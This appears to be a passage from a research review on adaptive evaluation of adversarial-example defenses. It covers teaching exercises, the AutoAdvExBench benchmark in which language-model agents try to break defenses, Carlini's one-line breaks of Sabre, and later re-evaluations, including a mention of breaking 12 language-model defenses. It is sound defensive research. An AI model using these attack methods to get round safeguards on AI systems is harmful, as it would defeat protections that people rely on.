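The answer may not be zero. Most pixels in MNIST are pure black. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can raise a black pixel to 0.15, which the defense rounds to 0.133, so a slightly smaller change reaches the network. The undefended network kept 75.14% accuracy at a budget of 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives about 47% at 0.133, almost exactly what Hummel and colleagues measured with the defense. The match is partly luck, since the true curve is not straight, but it suggests that the rounding did little more than shrink the perturbation.

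Whether it shrinks the perturbation depends on the budget:

| Budget | Change to a black pixel after rounding | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | Defender |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | Attacker |
| 0.09 | 0.067 | Defender |
| 0.12 | 0.133 | Attacker |
| 0.15 | 0.133 | Defender |
| 0.17 | 0.200 | Attacker |

With a budget of 0.17, the rounding enlarges the change to 0.20, where the undefended network kept only 6.02% accuracy. So the defense probably makes the network less robust at 0.17. Hummel and colleagues tested the defense only at 0.15, a budget where rounding happens to help. A student who reaches this explanation has learned more than one who runs BPDA and reports the result.

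In an experiment on text from the same study, Hummel and colleagues trained a spam filter on a public collection of text messages, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. They then altered some spam messages with a fixed series of edits, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding stray spaces and appending a harmless phrase. None of the messages they display changed from spam to not spam. They avoided any automated search for edits that would fool the filter, partly for ethical reasons, and say the result does not show that such filters are robust in general.

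Yet they also conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the kind of data. The experiments can't support that, because they attacked the images by following the model's gradients and the messages with a list of edits written in advance, so any difference could come from the attacks. If they had tested the digits with a fixed list of smudges, the image classifier might have looked robust too.

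### Assignments, and what the grading rewards

Course pages often give the weight of an assignment without describing the task. In Chen's National Taiwan University course, *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, Fall 2020* (2020), two programming homeworks each counted for 15% of the grade. Chen set one of them on the day the class reading included the 2018 attack on nine defenses, and gave students four weeks. According to the course description, students would design and implement both attacks and ways of making models more robust, but the schedule does not show whether they had to adapt an attack to a defense.

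Other courses let students choose whether to break a defense. At Illinois, Li graded one presentation, three reading reviews and a final project, which could involve breaking a defense. For a coursework paper at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy in Ukraine, *Adversarial robustness and attacks in Deep Learning*, Kuzmenko (2022) ran combinations of attacks on three published defenses. This is closer to an adaptive evaluation, although running existing attacks is only the start of one.

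Some teaching material includes no attack. In an open textbook from eCampusOntario, learners imagine designing a defense and describe the strategies they would use. They are also asked whether combining several strategies gives better protection. Athalye and colleagues expected little gain from combining weak defenses, but a student who only discusses the question can answer "yes, because the attacker has more to overcome" without finding out what is wrong with that answer.

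In coding exercises, an instructor can give students a defense to attack, or ask them to build a defense and then attack it. If the instructor supplies the defense, graders can give partial credit, since an attack that lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 40% has partly succeeded.

AutoAdvExBench notes that gradient-free attacks can break many defenses, so a student might succeed in these exercises by running a standard black-box attack for long enough, without understanding the defense. Instructors could mostly prevent this by also asking for a short written diagnosis and a prediction of what happens when one part of the defense is removed.

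Grading a student's defense is harder. Suppose the instructor announces that the grade will be the accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. One student uses adversarial training and gets about 46%, as Mądry and colleagues did. Another takes an ordinary network and rounds the pixels before classifying them. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so this network might score 85% under PGD. The second student would then earn the higher grade, even though an attacker using BPDA would fool that network on nearly every image.

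The second student may not have cheated. Most people who try several ideas and keep the one with the best score will end up with something that blocks the announced attack, and a good grade then leads them to believe they worked the right way. They learn to stop when a known attack fails, which is the mistake the guideline was written to prevent. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack makes this mistake less likely, but the student is still trying to block an announced attack.

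An instructor can announce the threat model without specifying the attack. Students would submit a defense with their own estimate of its robust accuracy, and staff or classmates would then attack it. The grade could depend partly on how close the estimate was to the accuracy measured under attack. For example, if the student with adversarial training claims 46% and attackers reduce accuracy to 44%, the estimate is off by 2 points, while the other student's claim of 85% would be off by 84 points if attackers reduced accuracy to 1%.

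This takes a lot of staff time, and a defense may survive only because its attackers were weak or busy. Having several classmates attack each defense would spread the work and make the results depend less on luck. It would also give every student practice in both attacking and defending.

### Language models on the same exercises

AutoAdvExBench provides the most detailed scores for the self-study exercises, but they come from language models. Its designers combined the 24 exercises with 51 implementations of real defenses from 46 papers. To find these defenses, they searched more than 600,000 papers, identified 211 defenses with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

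The language model gets the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defense. It works as an agent, meaning that it can read and write files, run programs and revise its attack after seeing the results. The designers gave it four tasks in order:

1. Make the defended model run on an image and return a probability for each class.
2. Make that calculation differentiable, so that it has usable gradients.
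3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD.

They count a defense as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half its accuracy without an attack. The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version, and the other two from the *AutoAdvExBench* paper published at ICML that summer.

| Agent | Homework-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
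|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% figure is slightly uncertain. The March text gives six of 51 (12%), while a figure caption gives nine of 51 for the same model. The results for individual defenses are more consistent with six, but the gap is large with either count.

The designers conclude that success on homework-style code is weak evidence of success on real code. They tracked where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defenses in the March version, got stuck. Of the 51 defenses, it completed the forward calculation for 31, made 22 differentiable, got a working FGSM attack on 13 and succeeded on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the forward calculation, before it had to work with gradients.

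Old software caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version 1 does not have. Excluding those 16, the agent's success rate on real defenses would have been 31% instead of 21%.

The failures at later stages are more relevant to adaptive evaluation. When a defense had a step with no derivative, the agent usually couldn't find a workable substitute. In one case it wrote its own gradient for the step, which returned the sum of the input pixels. This gradient isn't zero, so the program ran without errors, but it doesn't indicate how to change the input to fool the classifier. The agent had copied the form of BPDA, which also replaces the true gradient, but missed its purpose, which is to use a replacement that resembles what the step does. The designers report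 that when obfuscated gradients stopped PGD, the model never correctly identified a fix.

Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark counts success. The real defenses include several kinds of adversarial training, which no known attack breaks by this standard. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack. For TRADES and two similar methods in the benchmark, the agents' best attacks left between 57% and 62%. A human expert would also have failed to break these, so even a perfect attacker would score well below 100% on the real set. The homework set probably has few such cases, since agents together broke 20 of its 24 exercises. The four they didn't break make up two of the matching pairs.

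### What the gap means for homework

Simplified exercises leave out part of the job. A student who has broken ten simplified defenses may still not know how to get a stranger's code running, find the step that blocks the gradient among hundreds of irrelevant lines, and confirm that the copy behaves like the original. Experts struggle with this too, as when the faulty copy of SAP misled its attackers for two years. A course could begin with simplified exercises and end with an attack on the code in a published repository. The benchmark's four tasks would make a reasonable marking scheme for that assignment, since a student stuck on the first task needs different help from one whose gradient is useless.

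The results are much weaker evidence that homework fails to prepare people. Homework is meant to provide practice, but the benchmark only measures how well a model does on each set. It doesn't test whether practicing on the exercises improves performance on real defenses.

Models also fail differently from students. A student who calls a function that doesn't exist looks it up or installs the right version. A model may have seen attack papers, or solutions to the exercises, in its training data. The designers doubt that this matters much, partly because giving a model the published attack on a defense did not significantly raise its success rate. Most students would surely benefit from reading the solution, which is another reason not to treat models and students alike.

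The rankings also warrant some caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 18 of the 24 homework exercises and Claude Opus 4 solved 19, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as large a share of real defenses. With so few exercises, and probably fewer distinct ones, a homework score cannot distinguish a moderately good attacker from a much better one. The same may be true for a class of students. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

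Neither AutoAdvExBench nor the study by Hummel and colleagues measured how much people learned. To test whether exercises teach adaptive evaluation, a researcher could randomly assign students either to break several defenses or to spend the same time reading attack papers, then give everyone an unfamiliar defense to attack. This defense should need a different attack from the ones students practised, or the test would only measure memory. The test should also include a robust defense, to see whether students can say it is robust without overclaiming.

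If half of the readers and three quarters of the exercise group would succeed, such a study would need about 58 students in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few seminars have that many, so several universities would have to run the same exercises and pool their results.

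## Defenses that failed after the guidelines were published

Until someone runs a proper experiment on students, published defenses are the best evidence of whether researchers have learned to evaluate adaptively. Anyone who has designed a defense since 2020 could have read the 2018 attack paper, the guideline and the thirteen worked examples first. If their evaluation is still weak, either this material did not reach them or it did not help them enough. The evidence is indirect, because a paper rarely shows who ran the tests, when they trained or what they had read.

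### Sabre

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top computer security conferences, accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a defense that filters an image by frequency and reconstructs it to remove adversarial noise. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Carlini (2024) reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that changing one line of the evaluation code cut Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The same day he posted a plainer account on his website, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

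The published results already contained two impossible figures. Diallo and Patras reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy cannot exceed 10%, as Carlini and his co-authors had pointed out in two earlier papers.

The other figure was 94% accuracy under attack, compared with 83% without an attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defense improves accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, returning the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. He was right, because a real attacker can always leave the image unchanged. An evaluator who included the unchanged image among the attacks and kept the worst result for each image would have reported at most 83%.

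### The faulty line

Diallo and Patras had applied BPDA to Sabre's transformation of the image, replacing the transformation's true gradient with an approximation. The true gradient was evidently usable, because the attack succeeded once Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper.

A toy filter, much simpler than Sabre's, shows how an unnecessary stand-in can ruin an attack:

1. The filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, a. In a smooth picture this changes very little, so the filter seems a good candidate for BPDA.
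2. The classifier's score for the wrong class is 3 times the first filtered pixel minus 2 times the second. Both filtered pixels equal a, so the score is 3a − 2a = a.
3. With a budget of 8, the attacker should raise both pixels by 8, which raises the score by 8.
4. BPDA treats the filter's derivative as 1, as if the filter were absent. The attacker then sees weights of +3 and −2, raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8.
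5. The average stays the same, so the score does too. Further steps in the same direction change nothing.

If a step has a correct gradient that an attacker can use, the attacker should use it.

### The repairs and the replies

When Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the error, they replied that their first code release had been incomplete. They released a new version with a component that their paper did not describe. They said they had left it out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepted that released code may contain bugs, but he thought this reply contradicted itself. If the component was unnecessary, the defense was insecure as published, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

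The new component was a rounding step. The code that Carlini printed sets the number of decimal places from the perturbation budget. Applied to pixels between 0 and 1, it works out as follows:

| Setting | Budget | Rounds to | Effect of the largest allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Whole numbers | A black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1 |
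| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Nearest 0.1 | About 63% of pixel values are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each crossing changes the pixel by 0.1 |

Rounding therefore gives some protection on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white. On colour photographs it can give the attacker more than three times the intended change. Rounding also blocks the gradient, as in the rounding classifier from earlier sections. This time the evaluation required BPDA, but the code did not include it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense.

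Diallo and Patras then said that the rounding needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, he emailed them six times over six weeks without receiving a description or the code, and an appeal to the conference's program chairs did not help. He then published his paper. In late May they sent him an update that changed about 300 lines of code. He broke it by disabling one line and recorded the result in his paper.

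The record of this correspondence comes from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute. But his main claims do not depend on it, because other researchers can make the same three one-line changes and check the results.

### Which checks would have caught it

| Check | What it gives for Sabre | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget until accuracy must fall to guessing | Over 60% where 10% is the limit | Yes, from the published figure alone |
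| Compare with accuracy without an attack | 94% under attack, 83% without | Yes, from the published figures alone |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It would not have depended on the faulty gradient | Probably |
| Plant an adversarial example and look for it | The faulty gradient would have had to find it | Probably |
| Double the number of steps | More steps in a wrong direction | Perhaps not |
| Use an adaptive attack | The code already used BPDA | Not by itself |
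| Release the code | Carlini found the error there | Yes, but only after acceptance |

The first two checks need no code or skill at attacking, so a reviewer with the guideline open could have done both in a few minutes. But a reviewer who asked only whether the designers had tried an adaptive technique would have been satisfied, because the evaluation used one.

The same conference had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Carlini described a defense from S&P 2023. Its paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so changing each pixel by up to 1 is already enough to turn any image into any other. The paper also reported that attackers still failed when they could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of a handwritten digit.

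### Patches on object detectors

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern that an attacker puts into a scene, for example on someone's clothes so that an object detector misses the person. The attacker can freely change the pixels inside the patch but not those outside it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 published defenses, two of which come with proofs, against 13 kinds of patch attack on 11 detectors.

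The evaluation used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how reliably a detector finds people. Against patches made without considering the defenses, the undefended detectors averaged 30.74. The best defense, NutNet, raised this to 76.53, and DIFFender, the weakest of the nine defenses without proofs, raised it to 56.23.

When Zheng and colleagues adapted the patches to each defense, NutNet was easier to bypass than DIFFender, so the ranking under fixed attacks was a poor guide to robustness. SAC, which tries to locate and remove the patch, was easy to bypass. So was LGS, which looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, because the attackers could require the patch to be smooth. PAD largely withstood the attacks. Overall, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defenses.

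Their explanations of why PAD and DIFFender held up are less reassuring. They say PAD is robust partly because its large, complex model makes gradient-based optimisation hard, and that DIFFender benefits from its randomness. Athalye and colleagues had described both properties in 2018 as reasons an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. An evaluator who sees either property should repair the attack, using EOT for the randomness and perhaps BPDA for the gradients, before calling the defense robust.

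PAD's slowness may also have protected it. It takes about 30 seconds per image, so a hundred attack steps on one image would take at least 50 minutes. This is inconvenient for a researcher but would not stop a determined attacker.

Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for two other defenses, Jedi and Zmask. Jedi looks for unusually disordered areas of the image, and Zmask for unusually strong activity inside the network. The argument is that a patch that avoids these traits is also worse at fooling the detector. This argument doesn't depend on gradients being hard to compute, and an evaluator could test it with any attack.

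### Reconstructing faces from a model

In a model inversion attack, the attacker has a trained face-recognition network and tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. The attacker typically uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a face, and adjusts the numbers until the face-recognition network gives a high confidence score that the face belongs to a particular person. Designers of defenses try to make these reconstructions fail.

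A failed reconstruction may mean that the training data is safe or only that the attack was weak, and robust accuracy has the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that most designers had tested against one attack with its published settings, even when their defense changed the gradients the attack relied on.

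Smith and colleagues adapted that attack in two ordinary ways. They made the initial learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, ten times larger, and they replaced the loss. One replacement was cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to the logit of the target person is

p − 1

where p is the network's probability for that person. This shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, so the attack stalls once the network is confident. The other replacement, cross-entropy with negative label smoothing, changes the derivative to about

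p − 1.05

which is still −0.05 when p reaches 1. The attacker therefore always has a direction to follow.

The results below are for FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. Each percentage is the share of reconstructions that a separate network classified as the intended person, so a lower percentage means better privacy.

| Defense | Standard attack | Worst case, with adapted attacks | Designers' own adaptive test |
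|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | Not applicable |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | Changed the loss and the learning rate, but never together |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | None that Smith and colleagues mention |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | Attackers with varying knowledge of the defense |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | Attackers who knew which parts of images the defense erased |

Some of this increase is automatic, because Smith and colleagues kept the worst result of the standard and adapted attacks, so the figure could not fall. Measured leakage also rose for the undefended network, which shows that the standard attack was weak. The more important change is the loss of claimed protection. NegLS appeared to cut leakage to about an eighth of the undefended level under the standard attack, but only to about seven tenths under the adapted attacks.

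Every defended network still leaked less than the undefended one. On a second collection of faces, the figure for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues count nine defenses in their study, but one of these, AT-AT, is a training method built to demonstrate a theory rather than to serve as a practical defense.

The other eight come from seven papers. At least three of those papers included some kind of adaptive attack but still reported far too little leakage. The NegLS evaluation came closest, since it tested a higher learning rate and cross-entropy, but it tested them separately and so missed attacks that need both.

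### Graphs and language models

A graph neural network classifies items partly by their connections, such as citations between papers. An attacker can mislead it by adding or removing connections. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) surveys 49 defenses from prestigious machine-learning venues and concludes that almost no work proposing such a defense had tested it adaptively. Every defense the researchers then attacked was less robust than its designers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network.

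*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers no longer test most language model defenses against strong adaptive attacks. The team broke 12 defenses chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, so the result doesn't show what share of all defenses would fail.

### How common are failures?

Carlini writes that he has broken over 30 published defenses, and in every case above at least some of the defenses failed. This doesn't show that nearly all defenses fail, because re-evaluators choose defenses that look suspicious or that would make an instructive example.

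Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses, 20 of them are flawed, and 15 of the flawed ones come with an impossible figure. A re-evaluator who attacks only those 15 breaks all of them, although the true failure rate is 20%. The re-evaluator would have the same perfect record if 90 of the 100 were flawed. The unbroken defenses can't be assumed sound either, because many have not been re-evaluated.

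Estimating a failure rate requires choosing the sample before looking for faults. The best-known study of this kind, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), covers machine learning in security generally. It checked 30 papers from ten years of top security conferences for ten common pitfalls, such as unrepresentative data, weak baselines and unrealistic threat models. All 30 papers had at least three. Spurious correlations, where a model learns an accidental feature of the data, appeared in only six.

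These figures show that evaluation errors are common even in papers accepted at the top conferences. But they are weak evidence about adaptive evaluation, because most of the ten pitfalls do not involve an attacker, the papers include work on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, and many of them appeared before the 2019 guideline.

A later study in the same style, *Chasing Shadows* (2025), covers security research that uses or examines large language models. Every paper it examined had at least one pitfall, and their authors had discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls. Here too, most of the pitfalls are of other kinds, such as not specifying exactly which model was used.

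The 49 graph defenses are a better sample for this question, because the survey directly covered adaptive testing. But the survey gives "virtually no" instead of a count, and the researchers attacked only some of the surveyed defenses. For image classifiers, the closest thing to a rate comes from the 2020 AutoAttack study, in which 13 of 49 published models, about a quarter, lost more than ten points. That rate is probably too low, since AutoAttack misses some flaws.

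However, by 2020 most designers were at least trying an adaptive attack, and adversarial training has largely kept its measured robustness. Dummy-class defenses, which add a new mechanism to adversarial training, did lose much of theirs. The 2017 result from Mądry and colleagues suggests that a careful evaluation can hold up for years, at least for a defense that leaves the gradients usable.

### Ignorance, skill or incentives

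When asked why reviewers still accept defenses with obvious flaws, Carlini wrote, "Honestly, I have no idea." He guessed that people underestimate how hard the problem is. He argued that a reviewer who knows no complexity theory would still consult an expert before accepting a proof that P = NP, but that a claim to have solved adversarial examples does not make reviewers as suspicious. Other explanations are possible.

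If the designers did not know that an attack must adapt to the defense, their papers should contain only standard attacks. The graph defenses and much of the work on model inversion fit this pattern. Researchers in those fields had reason to think of their problem as separate, so they may not have learned of the principle.

Ignorance of the need to test against an adaptive attacker is a poor explanation for failures in image classification, where such testing has become textbook advice. Even *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a general guide, mentions a decade of methodology on it. Diallo and Patras knew of BPDA, since it was in their code, but they and their reviewers seem to have missed that accuracy cannot exceed 10% at a perturbation budget of 0.5.

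If defenses fail because researchers lack skill at adaptive evaluation, their papers should contain adaptive attacks that do not work. Sabre's evaluation code used BPDA where it weakened the attack, and the repaired version omitted it where it was needed. The NegLS team had both components of a better attack. Most of the thirteen teams whose defenses were broken in 2020 had also tried adaptive attacks. Lack of skill is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because anyone can inspect the attacks and see what was wrong with them.

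But a bug alone does not show a lack of skill. Carlini's own faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning went unnoticed for two years. Part of the skill is rechecking when a result looks odd, as Sabre's 94% accuracy under attack clearly did.

The third explanation is that nobody involved had much reason to look for flaws. Designers who improve the attack on their own defense can only lower its reported robustness, and may make the paper unpublishable. Reviewers are volunteers with many other papers to read, and Carlini concluded that those who accepted the two S&P defenses were either unable to judge them correctly or too overworked to do so. After publication, a researcher who breaks a defense gets little credit for it. Carlini estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could do it, and he finds it strange that dozens don't rush to attack each new defense at a leading conference.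 He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense at a top security conference before he did.

Incentives are harder to observe than bugs. Diallo and Patras responded to each attack by adding a component, and from outside we can't tell whether they were protecting a publication or sincerely believed that only the released code was at fault. The reviewers' failure is more telling, because checking the two impossible figures would have taken almost no time and didn't require an attack. Overwork could explain why nobody ran the code, but it is a weaker excuse for not questioning a model that does better under attack. Still, a reviewer who didn't know the grey-image argument would have missed the 60% figure, however strong the incentive to find it.

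Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had an incentive to attack the defenses hard. In earlier work, Torp, Smith and Breuer had proposed that networks that resist adversarial examples also leak more of their training data, but they had excluded several recent defenses that did not seem to fit. If those defenses leaked more than their designers had reported, the theory would apply more widely. With two simple changes, Smith and colleagues found leaks that some of the designers had looked for and missed. The relationship between robustness and leakage then predicted leakage better for defenses outside the group they had used to fit it. This doesn't prove that the original designers lacked motivation, since outsiders can also notice what designers overlook. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare how well the same people attack their own defenses and other people's.
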